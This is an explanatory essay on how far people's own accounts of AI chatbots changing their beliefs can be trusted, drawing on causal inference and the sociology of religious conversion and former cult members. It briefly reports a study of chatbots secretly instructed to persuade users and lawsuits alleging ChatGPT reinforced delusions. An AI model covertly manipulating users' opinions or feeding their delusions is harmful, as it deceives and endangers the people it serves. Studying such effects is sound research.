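# How reliable are people's own accounts of how an AI system changed their beliefs?

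## What does someone claim when they say an AI changed their mind?

Many people who use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT say that the conversations changed what they believe, or that they cannot stop having them. They say so in surveys, research interviews, news stories, support groups and lawsuits. An account is anything a person says about how their beliefs or habits changed and why. Most changes of mind leave little other evidence because nobody measured the person's views at the start, so researchers, journalists and courts rely on accounts. Researchers were asking how far to trust such accounts before chatbots existed. Sociologists have asked this about religious converts, psychologists about memory and introspection, and survey researchers about voters who say an event changed their opinion.

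One account can contain several claims. Ruth, an invented person, says that three months of talking to a chatbot turned her from an opponent of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone regardless of work or wealth) into a supporter. When an interviewer asks her to rate her views from 1 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support), she puts her old view at 3 and her present one at 7. Asked how the change happened, she says the chatbot answered her worry that people would stop working.

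Psychologists use scales of this kind. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) used one that ran from "completely disbelieve" to "completely believe" to record what students thought about spanking as a way to discipline children. They define a belief as only a judgement that a statement is true, whereas an attitude also includes how a person feels about the matter or what they wish were true. Ruth may support basic income both because she thinks the payment would reduce poverty and because she likes the idea. People rarely separate the two when they describe a change of mind, and "belief" can cover both as long as the researcher asks the same question each time.

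### Five claims in one sentence

Ruth's sentence sounds like a single report, but it makes five claims, and she has different grounds for each.

| Claim | Ruth's version | What she has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier belief | "I was at 3" | Memory |
| Present belief | "I am at 7" | Her opinion as she considers the question now |
| Change | "I moved" | Her present opinion set against a remembered one |
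| Cause | "The chatbot did it" | Memory of the conversations, and a guess about what she would think without them |
| Route | "It answered my worry about work" | Memory of what struck her, and her own theory of how people get persuaded |

Ruth is best placed to report her present belief. Most philosophers accept that people have privileged access to their own current mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003). One explanation, from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, is that someone asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" answers by thinking about the world and doesn't need to inspect their own mind. Ruth likewise thinks about basic income, and the answer she reaches is her view. This method can still fail. The encyclopedia gives the example of Kate, who trusts her therapist and so believes him when he wrongly tells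 her that she distrusts her mother. A user who accepts a chatbot's description of her political outlook could make the same mistake.

Ruth can learn her current opinion of basic income by thinking about it now, but she has to remember her old one. The philosopher Maja Spener treats recollection as a separate kind of access with its own weaknesses. Wolfe and Williams point out that people can judge a change correctly only if they recall their earlier view correctly, so any error in the 3 she remembers carries over into her claim that she changed. Some people retell their past so that it fits what they believe now, which sociologists call biographical reconstruction.

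It is even harder for people to know what caused a change in their beliefs. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people routinely misidentify what influenced them. In one of their studies, people chose among identical products and explained their preference by quality, although the products' positions had apparently driven the choice. Wilson later conceded that people do have privileged access to the cause of a response when their conscious thinking produces it. So if Ruth weighed an argument about work incentives and found it sound, she may well know that she did. But she has no comparable access to the effect of a chatbot repeatedly listing the benefits of basic income before the costs. And even if she perfectly remembered weighing the argument, she could not tell from that what she would think today if she had never opened the chatbot.

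### Actual change, perceived change and causal effect

Actual change is a person's present belief minus a measured baseline, meaning a belief that somebody recorded before the person met the influence. Perceived change is present belief minus a recalled baseline, which is what the person later says they used to believe, or else the change they report when someone asks about it directly. The causal effect is the difference between what the person believes now and what they would believe now had they not used the AI system:

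causal effect = Y(with AI) − Y(without AI)

Ruth answers 7 now and remembers being at 3 before her first conversation with the chatbot, so her perceived change is 7 − 3 = 4. Suppose a survey recorded her at 5 the week before that conversation. Her actual change is then 7 − 5 = 2. Suppose she also lost her job that summer, and that this alone would have moved her to 6. The causal effect of the chatbot is the difference between her answer and the one she would have given to the same question on the same date without it, which is 7 − 6 = 1. Her account includes only the perceived change.

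With luck, a researcher may find the old survey, but nobody can observe Y(without AI), because Ruth did use the chatbot. The statistician Paul Holland named this difficulty the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) explains that an observer can see how a person responds to a treatment or how the same person responds without it, but never both. Holland compared a light switch with a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Anyone can flick the switch on and off and reasonably assume that the bulb behaves the same way each time, but the pupil can't go back and spend the same year without the programme.

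Sometimes it is easy to guess what would have happened without an influence. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, give the example of a skydiver who lands safely. Nobody saw the same jump without a parachute, but everyone knows it would have been fatal. They expect guesses about attitudes to be much less reliable. They propose a counterfactual format that asks people what they think now and then what they would think without the influence, which at least makes people state their guess.

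Most people who tell a story like Ruth's make the guess without noticing. She was at 3 before, so she assumes she would still be at 3 without the AI. Holland describes scientists making the same assumption about laboratory equipment when they take an earlier reading as what the machine would do now, and he stresses that nobody can test it. The assumption is often reasonable for a machine in a quiet room, but much less so for a woman who spent the same three months reading the news, arguing with her brother and losing her job.

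Researchers can estimate the missing term for a group by randomly assigning who gets the treatment. The average answer of the people who did not get it then stands in for what the treated people would have answered without it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used this method to study opinions on basic income. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions: an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of the covert version moved opinion by an average of 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely answers spread), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36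 standard deviations, or about half a point.

These are good estimates of an average effect, but no participant could use them to work out the effect on their own views. An average of 0.05 points is equally consistent with everyone moving slightly and with a few people moving as far as Ruth says she did while the rest stayed where they were.

The size of an effect also depends on what it is compared with. Everyone in that experiment used a chatbot for eight weeks, so the 0.034 measures what the hidden instructions added to ordinary use, not the effect of using a chatbot instead of not using one. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, call the alternative used for comparison the "counterfactual foil". Their example is Ann, who took two aspirins for a headache and might instead have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head. If Ruth had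 not used an AI system, she might have spent those evenings watching television or reading books about basic income. Each alternative gives a different Y(without AI), and so a different effect.

### From the group back to the person

Scientists usually ask what effect a treatment will have. Ruth is instead making a claim about what caused a known outcome, as people do in most lawsuits. Dawid and colleagues show how far trial results can answer questions about such causes. In their made-up trial, 30 of every 100 people who take aspirin lose their headache, compared with 12 of every 100 who don't take it. Ann took aspirin and her headache went away, and they ask how likely it is that the aspirin was the cause.

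At most 12 of the 30 would have recovered anyway, so the drug caused at least 18 of the 30 recoveries, or 60%. At the other extreme, none of the 30 would have recovered without it, and the 12 who get better untreated are different people, whose recovery aspirin would have prevented. The probability therefore lies between 60% and 100%, and a larger trial of the same kind would not narrow the range. This range assumes that Ann resembles the people in the trial and that her decision to take a pill is unrelated to how bad her headache was.

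The same arithmetic applies to opinions. Suppose 10 of every 100 opponents of basic income would come to support it within three months without talking to a chatbot, and 15 of every 100 would if they talked to one. At most 10 of those 15 would have changed their minds anyway, so the probability that any one of them changed because of the chatbot is somewhere between one third and 1. A civil court that requires causation to be more likely than not couldn't decide the question from those figures alone.

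Dawid and colleagues also warn against speaking of "the" cause. In their example, Ted smoked for 20 years beside a polluted road and developed lung cancer. It can be true both that smoking caused his cancer and that pollution did. The same may be true of Ruth's job loss and her chatbot. If she would have stayed an opponent had either been missing, then "the chatbot changed my mind" and "losing my job changed my mind" are both correct.

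### How an account can be wrong

A missed influence occurs when an AI system changes a person's belief but the person does not report it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) argues that a person's belief can depend on a chatbot's output even when she feels she reached it alone. In a hypothetical example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and keeps shopping there, although her own values might have led her to the cheaper Aldi. The paper argues that this can happen but does not measure how often it does.

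People may not notice that an AI influenced them, and *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) contains a hint of this. In the experiment, some groups included a bot, and participants chose their reasons for updating their opinions from a list. Those in groups with a bot more often chose new information from sources outside the experiment, although the bot was the only difference between the groups. The researchers were unsure how to interpret this and suggested that participants may have meant the facts the bot cited. People who don't notice an influence can't report it, so even a very large collection of accounts will leave them out.

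False attribution is the opposite error, in which a person credits or blames the AI system for a change it did not cause. Ruth may have supported basic income all along, or her job loss alone may have changed her mind. Chance can also look like an effect. People who give an unusually high rating one day tend to give a lower one the next time, a pattern known as regression to the mean. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether talking to an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories, in *Just the Facts*, they allowed for this pattern by having some believers chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Outside an experiment there is no such comparison group, and a person whose belief would have weakened anyway can easily credit the chatbot.

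An account can also name the right cause but get the size of the change wrong. With the numbers assumed above, Ruth is right that the chatbot moved her, but it moved her by one point and she reports four. Four points is half the length of her scale, while the open conversation about basic income moved people by an average of about an eighth of their scale. Some people move much further than the average, so this comparison is only a reason to look for an old record of her views.

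A person can also be right that a chatbot changed their mind but wrong about how. Suppose Ruth had credited the chatbot's patience over many evenings. Costello and colleagues tested what made their AI persuasive by removing possible factors one at a time. Replacing the dialogue with a single tailored message left the effect largely intact, while telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments reduced it substantially. If views on basic income change as conspiracy beliefs do, the chatbot's patience probably didn't change Ruth's mind. People can also be wrong about which position the chatbot took, as participants in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) often were. Checking the chat log, the stored text of the conversations, can correct that mistake but can't establish which reply persuaded the person.

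None of these errors involves lying. Ruth lies if she remembers being at 5 and says 3. If she honestly remembers 3 but the old survey recorded 5, she is mistaken, and she will repeat the 3 even under oath. An oath or a close look at her motives may expose a lie, but neither helps with a sincere error. Institutions do not always allow for such errors. Claimants in Australian refugee hearings have to be "omniscient narrators" of their own lives, a phrase *Thinking About Thinking* (2026) takes from the legal scholar Anthea Vogl. An official who expects that much self-knowledge can mistake an ordinary gap in it for dishonesty.

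### Who asks, who listens and what the speaker gains

A survey respondent answers a stranger's fixed question in a few seconds and gains almost nothing by shading the answer, so the weak point is the question itself. In February 2026, a Pew Research Center survey, *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026), asked US adults whether using chatbots helps or hurts their productivity, knowledge and creativity. Respondents can answer properly only by comparing their lives with chatbots to what their lives would have been like without them, and nothing in the question helps them do that.

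In a research interview, a good interviewer can ask what else was going on at the time, or whether any old messages survive. But the speaker usually knows what the research is about and is talking to an attentive listener who came to hear about AI. Questions can also be leading. When a participant's belief had weakened, Costello and colleagues asked what the person had found persuasive about the AI's comments. That was a sensible way to learn how the comments might have persuaded people, but it assumed that they were the cause.

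A testimonial is an account that someone gives in public, usually to support or warn against something. Micky Small, a 54-year-old woman in Los Angeles, gave one for CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, an article about delusions among ChatGPT users. She had gone to a beach at sunset to meet a writer named Aven, who never came. A friend or a phone record could confirm whether she went to the beach, but not what ChatGPT did to her beliefs.

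Editors also shape testimonials. The technology site TechRadar gave two headlines to Caddy's (2026) first-person piece, *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about things I strongly believe*. In one, ChatGPT "knew exactly how to persuade me," while in the other it "almost" changed her mind.

The causal claim matters most in lawsuits. *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus* (Prada, 2026) reports on a Californian who is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions during a manic episode, before he attempted suicide. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the exposure, a test described in *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023). A plaintiff therefore has to assert a causal effect, which nobody can observe. In this case, the complaint itself mentions a manic episode that could have fed the delusions without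 any chatbot. The man could win damages, which is a reason to check his account, and the lawsuit gives OpenAI the motive and legal means to do so.

### Claims of dependence

"I became dependent on it" relies less on memory of a past opinion than "it changed my mind" does, because it describes a pattern of behaviour that may still be going on. Dependence is use of an AI system that a person finds hard to reduce and that harms or displaces other parts of life. Parts of this pattern leave records, such as hours of use, messages sent at three in the morning and failed attempts to stop. Guingrich and colleagues add a form of dependence that the user may not feel as a craving, in which habitual reliance on a tool weakens a skill until the person cannot manage without the tool. This loss of skill becomes apparent only when the tool is unavailable.

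A claim that chatbot use "displaces" other activities also depends on a comparison no one can observe. Someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night may have given up evenings with friends to do so, or may have had no such evenings to give up. Usage logs can confirm the four hours, but not how the person would otherwise have spent them. How accurately people estimate those hours is a separate measurement problem.

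## Why do converts retell their past to fit their new beliefs?

Sociologists ran into the problem of recalled baselines when they asked religious converts why they had converted. Most of their evidence about the causes of conversion came from the converts themselves, who described their earlier lives. Snow and Machalek (1983) argued in *The Convert as a Social Type* that this evidence is inherently flawed, because conversion changes how people see their past.

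Their argument grew out of David Snow's year and a half of fieldwork in Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement that arrived from Japan in 1960 and claimed more than 200,000 followers by 1975. Its members chant to a sacred scroll and try to persuade others to chant. Snow went to meetings about three nights a week for over a year, joined recruiting trips and visited members at home. Not everyone he met knew he was doing research. When members called on him at recruitment meetings, he gave an "experience", the movement's word for a testimony.

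Snow noticed that some members of the movement talked and reasoned quite differently from others. He and Richard Machalek therefore distinguish converts from people who merely join. They define a convert as someone who has exchanged one "universe of discourse" for another. A universe of discourse is the broad framework of shared meanings through which a person interprets life. Nobody can observe that exchange directly, so they looked for signs of it in speech. They found four: converts retell their past, explain everything by a single kind of cause, refuse to compare their faith with others, and act as converts in every part of their lives.

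### How converts talk

Biographical reconstruction was the easiest of these habits to hear. One young woman had spent the year before she joined "screaming and protesting" for a cause she no longer believed was right. A sixteen-year-old remembered almost failing at school and caring only about weekends, her boyfriend and getting high with friends. "I was really a bum," she said. A married couple said they had thought they were happy together until chanting made them see how many illusions stood between them.

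The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann had already described this way of talking in the 1960s, in *The Social Construction of Reality*, and summed it up as "then I thought ... now I know". They also wrote that converts may invent events and insert them "wherever they are needed to harmonize the remembered with the reinterpreted past". Snow and Machalek agree that such converts are not lying. A convert who has come to see his old life as miserable will search his memory for evidence of misery and believe what he finds.

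Converts also come to explain everything in the same way, which Snow and Machalek call a "master attribution scheme". Most people use different explanations for different events, blaming a lost job on the economy and a quarrel on tiredness. The Buddhist converts blamed themselves for nearly all their problems. A 25-year-old man who had drifted from job to job used to think his problems were always somebody else's fault, but now believed he had caused them all himself. Converts to political movements tend to blame outside causes instead. Members of the National Farm Organization, an American farmers' movement, were less likely than other farmers to blame themselves for their difficulties and more likely to blame how markets worked.

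This habit makes a convert's account especially weak evidence about causes. If a woman would credit chanting for any improvement in her life, whatever its cause, a researcher can learn almost nothing from her account about what caused a particular improvement. She may still be right, but the researcher will need other evidence to find out.

The two remaining habits matter less for judging converts' accounts. Converts reject comparisons between their movement and other groups, as one woman did when a recruit likened the movement's recruiting to that of Christians and Hare Krishnas. They also take on the role of convert in everything they do. One convert, who hoped to become a nationally ranked tennis player, felt during two tournaments that he was playing for world peace.

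In *Conversion or commitment?*, Staples and Mauss (1987) reasonably questioned whether this approach identifies conversion or only commitment. A woman who grew up in the movement could also trace everything to karma, reject comparisons and think of her faith at work and on the tennis court. Those habits would show her commitment, even though she had never converted. Snow's own testimony also suggests that someone can learn to talk in the expected way without converting. Biographical reconstruction is harder to explain as mere commitment, because a lifelong believer has no earlier unbelief to reinterpret. McKinnon (2022) reports in *The sociology of conversion narratives* that later researchers, including Staples and Mauss, have generally found support for this part of the theory, and that it has been useful for studying converts to other groups.

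### Why interviewing more converts does not help

Researchers who want to know why people convert need to know what those people's lives and motives were like beforehand. They usually learn this by interviewing converts afterwards, when the converts already judge their past by their new beliefs. Snow and Machalek concluded that converts' descriptions of their earlier lives are therefore partly a result of the conversion, and that researchers who treat them as a cause are reversing cause and effect.

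Suppose many converts say their lives used to feel empty, but only because their new faith taught them to see their past that way. A researcher may wrongly conclude that feelings of emptiness lead people to convert. Interviewing another hundred converts would not correct the mistake, because they would give the same account. Snow and Machalek conclude that studies relying only on converts cannot explain conversion, because conversion changes how converts describe their past.

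Converts are more likely to be wrong about how bad things were, and about why they changed, than about which side they used to be on. The sixteen-year-old's school could confirm her marks, but "bum" is a judgment she made after she joined. The married couple said they used to think they were happy, which may be an accurate report of their old belief even though they now reject it. Anyone who says "then I thought ... now I know" has to state the old belief before correcting it.

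The study by Snow and Machalek gives researchers good reason to distrust converts' memories, but it can't be used to estimate how inaccurate a typical memory is. They write that the converts' stories often contained exaggerations and fabrications. Their evidence is Snow's acquaintance with the people who told the stories, and they did not count the errors or compare the stories with records from before the conversions.

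### Groups teach their members how to tell the story

The group a convert joins helps shape the form of the convert's story. In 1978 the sociologist James Beckford published a study of how Jehovah's Witnesses account for their conversions. As McKinnon summarises it, the Witnesses made the Watchtower Society, the organisation behind their movement, the main character. They described coming to see the truth slowly and steadily rather than in a flash of inspiration, which matched the movement's teaching. Telling the story properly also showed other Witnesses that the teller was a competent member.

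Other groups teach different stories. English-speaking evangelicals have traditionally stressed a newfound belief. In studies from Venezuela and Malawi, born-again Christians talked mainly about giving up bad behaviour, as most people around them were already Christians. The neo-pagans whom the sociologist Erin Johnston studied said they had always been this way, although most had previously been active in another religion.

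Retelling can therefore hide a change as well as exaggerate one. Evangelicals have reason to remember a wide gap between their old and new lives, while neo-pagans have reason to remember no gap at all. If a researcher assumed that everyone overstates how much they changed and corrected every account downwards, the neo-pagans' accounts would become even less accurate.

Practice makes these stories smoother. McKinnon points out that by the time a sociologist hears a conversion story, the speaker has usually learned how such stories go and has often told this one before, dropping the details that do not fit. Snow and Machalek cite the sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, who observed that once people publicly support a movement, those around them treat them as supporters and expect them to remain so. Someone who has given a testimonial would therefore have to disappoint an audience to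 revise it.

### Stories need trouble

McKinnon argues that part of the distortion comes from storytelling itself, whatever group the teller belongs to. He takes this idea from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who built on Aristotle's account of tragedy. A story needs something to go wrong and a resolution. Many stories also have a moment of recognition, when it becomes clear where everything was leading. People tell their life stories knowing an ending they didn't know at the time, and they choose the events that lead up to it. McKinnon compares this to rereading a murder mystery, when the clues seem obvious because the reader already knows who did it.

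He applies the idea to John Lofland and Rodney Stark's 1965 model, which the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society calls the most often cited in conversion research. Lofland and Stark published it after studying early American followers of the Korean religious leader Sun Myung Moon. They proposed that a person converts when seven conditions accumulate. The person feels lasting tension, tends to look for religious solutions to problems, and comes to identify as a religious seeker. The person then meets the group at a turning point, forms a close bond with at least one member, has few ties outside the group or lets them weaken, and spends a lot of time with other converts.

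The early conditions look much like the opening of a story. Tension is the problem, and the turning point is the moment of recognition. The years of religious searching make the ending believable, since listeners would find it odd if someone with no interest in religion suddenly joined a sect. McKinnon suspects that if a convert left out the searching, an interviewer would keep asking about it until the convert mentioned some. Lofland and Stark may therefore have mistaken, at least in part, how people tell conversion stories for how people convert.

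McKinnon thinks that converts select their troubles to suit the story rather than make them up, since almost everyone has had some disappointments and crises to choose from. He points out that the same person would pick different events to explain why they deserve a job than to explain why they want a divorce. Ruth, the invented supporter of basic income who credits a chatbot with changing her mind, would also have to choose. If a researcher asks her how AI has affected her views, her story will probably lead up to the chatbot, and she may not mention losing her job. She may leave out the chatbot if someone asks her instead how unemployment changed her politics.

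Lofland and Stark could still be right despite the resemblance. Unhappy people may go looking for a new faith, and an accurate report of their search would also begin with a problem and end with a solution. McKinnon accepts that we cannot tell from the stories alone whether these converts had been unhappier than other people. Finding out requires information about people who did not convert.

### Were converts really more troubled than other people?

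Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, drew a random sample of 504 testimonies published in the Nichiren Shoshu newspaper between 1966 and 1974. In 69% of them, members recalled "spiritual" problems before they joined, such as a lack of purpose or a sense of powerlessness. About half (52%) recalled problems of character, such as heavy drinking or an uncontrollable temper, and 48% recalled trouble in their marriages or other relationships. Members mentioned about three problems on average. These accounts fit Lofland and Stark's model, which predicts that converts have such problems before they join.

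Snow and Phillips then looked at a 1957 University of Michigan survey of how American adults saw their own mental health. About 41% reported problems in their marriages, 75% had found it hard to raise their children, and 35% admitted to personality shortcomings. Another 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. The comparison is rough because survey respondents answered direct questions about their problems, whereas the members chose what to mention in a newspaper that printed testimonies partly to attract recruits. But it shows that a long list of past troubles is not enough to distinguish converts from other adults.

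In 1977, the sociologist Max Heirich more directly compared Catholic Pentecostals with people who had not converted. He counted people as converts if they said they belonged to the movement and reported receiving the baptism of the Holy Spirit. According to Snow and Machalek, he suggested that these converts tended to exaggerate how sinful they had been, which made their conversions seem more powerful. McKinnon considers this strong evidence that people exaggerate their past troubles after converting.

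Ullman's *Change of Mind or Heart?* (1979) found that converts reported markedly more stressful and traumatic childhoods than non-converts did, and were especially likely to report an absent father or conflict with him. This may be because conversion appeals to unhappy people. But the participants were adults recalling their childhoods, so the converts may also have remembered theirs as worse than they were.

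Adding non-converts therefore solves only half of the problem. If both groups report equal trouble, trouble probably does not explain why some of them converted. If converts report more, they may have had more trouble, or they may have learned to remember more of it. An absent father would leave traces in family records, and a sibling could confirm the conflict, but there may be no such evidence for a feeling of emptiness. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to question people before and after their beliefs change, as Burge (2020) did with three surveys that followed the same Americans over time.

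Some of Lofland and Stark's conditions are much easier for an outsider to check than others. A researcher at a meeting can see who befriends a newcomer and how often the newcomer returns, but only the convert can report inner tension before the first meeting. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies of groups that included Hare Krishnas, Mormons and a UFO cult. Close bonds with members and intensive contact with them were the only conditions that seemed indispensable in all ten. Snow and Phillips reached the same conclusion about Nichiren Shoshu. Both conditions are among those that depend least on a convert's memory. Greil and Rudy's result is not precise, however, because they often had to take the original researchers' word for what had happened.

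### From a new religion to a new opinion

All of this concerns people who took up a new faith, whereas Ruth has changed her mind about one policy. Snow and Machalek exclude cases like hers. They write that conversion is "no casual change of attitude, opinion, or belief", and they compare such lesser changes to rearranging the furniture. Their conclusion that converts cannot be impartial about their past therefore does not automatically apply to her.

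But Snow and Machalek think everyone retells their past, not only converts. They follow the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who held that people constantly reinterpret the past in the light of new experience. Mead wrote that even if historians had every document from Julius Caesar's time, each later generation would still see Caesar differently. According to Snow and Machalek, conversion greatly strengthens this ordinary process. Ruth should therefore show a weaker form of what the Buddhist converts showed.

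It is probably weaker in Ruth's case. Converts to a new religion have reason to reconsider their marriages, schooling and choice of career, whereas Ruth's new view of basic income affects little beyond her politics. She also has no congregation to teach her a standard story and ask her to repeat it. Berger and Luckmann thought converting was the easy part and continuing to take the new outlook seriously was hard. The eighteenth-century preacher George Whitefield learned this from experience. Unlike John Wesley, he did not organise the people he inspired into groups, and late in life he called them "a rope of sand".

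Research on religious change also supports a gradual scale, though only indirectly. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) compared Christian students who had experienced a conversion with students whose religiousness had changed without one and students whose religiousness had stayed the same. The two groups that had changed differed from the third, but not strongly from each other. The support is indirect because the study did not test how accurately the students remembered their past.

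The word "convert" is not a reliable guide to how thoroughly someone's outlook has changed. In *The Zeal of the Convert Revisited*, Beider used survey data from 2014 and found that Americans who had switched religion tended to be less committed to their new religion than lifelong members were. Many of them may have changed churches without coming to see their whole lives differently. Conversely, a man who believes that a chatbot has revealed his mission in life has joined no religion, but his outlook may have changed as thoroughly as that of any Buddhist in Snow's study.

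It is more useful to ask how much of a person's outlook changed, whether a group has taught them how to describe the change, and how often they have told the story. Someone who joins a support group for people harmed by chatbots may have changed only a few beliefs, yet hear the same kind of story every week and learn to tell one like it. The group could also encourage members to blame the chatbot for problems that had other causes, much as the farmers' movement taught its members to attribute their problems to the market. Former members of religious groups raise a similar difficulty, because they too tell their stories from a new standpoint.

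Ruth scores low on all three questions, so a researcher can reasonably trust her claim that she used to oppose basic income. Her recalled rating of 3 is less trustworthy, because she is now a supporter judging how strongly she once objected, much as the sixteen-year-old judged her schooldays after she had joined.

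## Are people who have left a movement better witnesses than those who stay?

Many people who say a chatbot misled them have already rejected what it led them to believe. CBS News published Micky Small's story in June 2026, more than a year after the evening she described. A person in her position has changed outlook twice, first by coming to believe something and then by rejecting it. If people who stop believing retell their past as Snow and Machalek's converts did, they may reinterpret both their time as believers and their life before it, often with a support group's help.

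Sociologists have argued about whether former or current members are better witnesses since the late 1970s, by which time thousands of young people had joined and left groups such as the Hare Krishnas, the Unification Church and the Children of God. Both former and current members knew these groups from the inside. Former members were free to criticise them but had reasons to present themselves as victims, while current members had reasons to protect the group.

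### Linda Epstein's two statements

In March 1975 the parents of Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna, tricked her into a hotel room in Toronto. They were working with Ted Patrick, an American who offered "deprogramming", which meant confronting members of new religions, often after abducting them, until they gave up their beliefs. After three nights Epstein signed a statement someone else had prepared. In it she said the movement's leaders had controlled her mind so completely that she would have killed her parents if ordered to. She also asked the authorities to remove her if she ever went back, whatever she might say at the time, because she would not be acting of her own free will.

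She went back that December. She swore an affidavit that she had rejoined by choice, and early in 1976 she told reporters she had signed the denunciation "under duress". She also said she had never been happy at home and had wanted more than anything to devote her life to finding God.

The denunciation is poor evidence about the Hare Krishnas. Epstein did not write it, and its most alarming claim is about how she would have responded to a hypothetical order. The request to ignore anything she said later also made the statement impossible to disprove, because staying away would be taken as proof that the deprogramming had freed her, and returning as proof that the group had regained control of her mind.

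The hotel room, the three nights and the prepared text support the claim in her retraction that she signed under pressure. Her claim about an unhappy home is weaker, because she made it after rejoining, when she had to justify choosing the movement over her family. It may still be true, and an old diary or a school friend might have helped to settle it. The two statements conflict only about her state of mind. Nobody disputed that she entered the room, signed the statement and later went back.

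Other people also returned after deprogramming. They made up one of four groups in *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, a psychiatric study of 50 current and former members. In 1984, the psychologist Michael Langone surveyed parents who had tried deprogramming, and 37% said their child had gone back to the group. A quarter of those children later left on their own.

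### Do a group's critics teach former members what to say?

Trudy Solomon argued in 1981 that former members take on the attitudes of the anti-cult movement, a loose network of parents, former members, counsellors and deprogrammers who campaigned against groups they saw as cults. Lewis (1986), in *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience*, tested this by surveying 154 former members of controversial religious movements and reached the same conclusion. The more contact people had with the anti-cult movement, the more likely they were to hold negative, stereotyped views of their old group.

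Bitter Winter, an online magazine critical of the anti-cult movement, reports on a 1999 French survey of former members of New Acropolis, an esoteric movement. Of those who had been in contact with anti-cult organisations, 80% believed that New Acropolis had brainwashed them, compared with 6.7% of the others. This correlation does not show that the contact caused the belief, because people whom a group has treated badly have more reason to seek help from its critics.

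The same gap as in France could appear even if critics changed no one's mind. In a hypothetical case, 100 people have left another group, which treated 25 of them badly. Twenty of those 25 seek help from the group's critics, as do five of the other 75. If everyone then reports truthfully how the group treated them, 20 of the 25 who sought help (80%) report bad treatment, compared with five of the 75 who did not (6.7%).

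Solomon's partial answer to this objection was that the anti-cult movement influenced former members even when they had not chosen the contact, as in a forced deprogramming. But parents decided whom to deprogram, and they may have acted more often when a group seemed especially harmful. Surveys of former members also miss people whom deprogramming failed to persuade, because they are still members. Epstein, for example, could have answered such a survey in the summer of 1975 but not a year later.

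Psychologists in Spain later found no sign of the pattern that Solomon and Lewis had described. They asked 101 former members of 27 groups to rate how abusive their group had been, on a scale from 28 to 140. The average rating was 103.1 among those who had received help from a cult-awareness association and 103.5 among those who hadn't. However, they recruited only people who already considered their old group abusive. This excluded people who looked back on their group fondly, whose views Lewis would expect to differ most.

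Critics of these groups are more likely to have given former members the idea of brainwashing than their memories of what happened. Brainwashing is a theory of how someone came to believe, and deprogrammers used it to justify their work. The sociologist Stuart Wright asked 45 people who had left three groups without outside intervention to choose among four descriptions of how they felt. Of these, 67% picked "wiser for the experience" and 9% picked "duped/brainwashed". A woman who learned the word "brainwashed" from a support group could still accurately remember working long hours without pay.

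How researchers find former members also matters. Langone points out in *Research on Destructive Cults* that samples drawn from the networks of organisations critical of cults tend to include more people who have gone through deprogramming or counselling. In a survey by Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and a colleague, 70% of the 426 former members had gone through deprogramming, compared with 13% of the 301 in Langone's own survey. The French survey instead used a list of former members, and Bitter Winter reports that only 11.7% of the 120 who replied had become active opponents of New Acropolis. That is 14 people, about ten of whom had been in contact with anti-cult organisations, so the 80% figure may describe very few people. Almost 72% of those who replied had simply moved on. In *Member versus Ex-member Profiles*, Lewis likewise found that former members of two other groups were generally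 positive about the groups they had left.

Former members who speak out are probably angrier than most people who leave, but they are not necessarily the worst affected. Langone suspects that the most distressed are often the hardest to trace, and notes that one researcher could find only 20 of 60 former members of a therapy group.

### Wilson's case against former members

The best-known argument for distrusting former members came from Bryan Wilson, an Oxford sociologist who had studied minority religions for more than forty years. His *Apostates and New Religious Movements* (1994) argued that neither researchers nor courts can "readily" regard former members as reliable. An apostate is someone who abandons a faith, and Wilson had in mind especially those who then attack it. Such people have to explain both why they joined and why they now condemn the group. Saying that they were lonely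 or depressed at the time, and that the group deceived them, answers both questions, moves the blame to the group, and helps them win back the respect of outsiders. Journalists then reward the most dramatic version.

Wilson identifies a real motive, but he does not show how often it leads former members to say something false. In 1990 he had taken an easier position to defend, asking only that researchers treat former members' evidence with "circumspection". In the same book he wrote that converts learn to explain their conversion in terms their fellow believers accept. By that reasoning, researchers should be just as cautious about people who stay.

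Other researchers objected to dismissing former members' accounts as a whole. In 1996, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki compared 105 former members of religious communities with 176 believers and found that the former members' answers were no less consistent. This makes careless invention less likely, although people can also repeat an honest mistake consistently. In *Seeing “Apostates” Clearly*, Thorn (2021) examined the reception of *Going Clear*, a book and film about Scientology that relied on former members. Thorn argued that scholars should stop assuming that such testimony is unreliable.

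### What happened when courts checked

In two court cases, outsiders could compare what former and current members said with other evidence. In the first, a grandmother in England sought custody of her grandchild, whose mother belonged to the Children of God, by then known as The Family. The judge, Alan Ward, ruled in 1995. He knew anti-cult organisations had helped the grandmother collect documents, so he watched for exaggeration and for second-hand stories that witnesses might present as their own.

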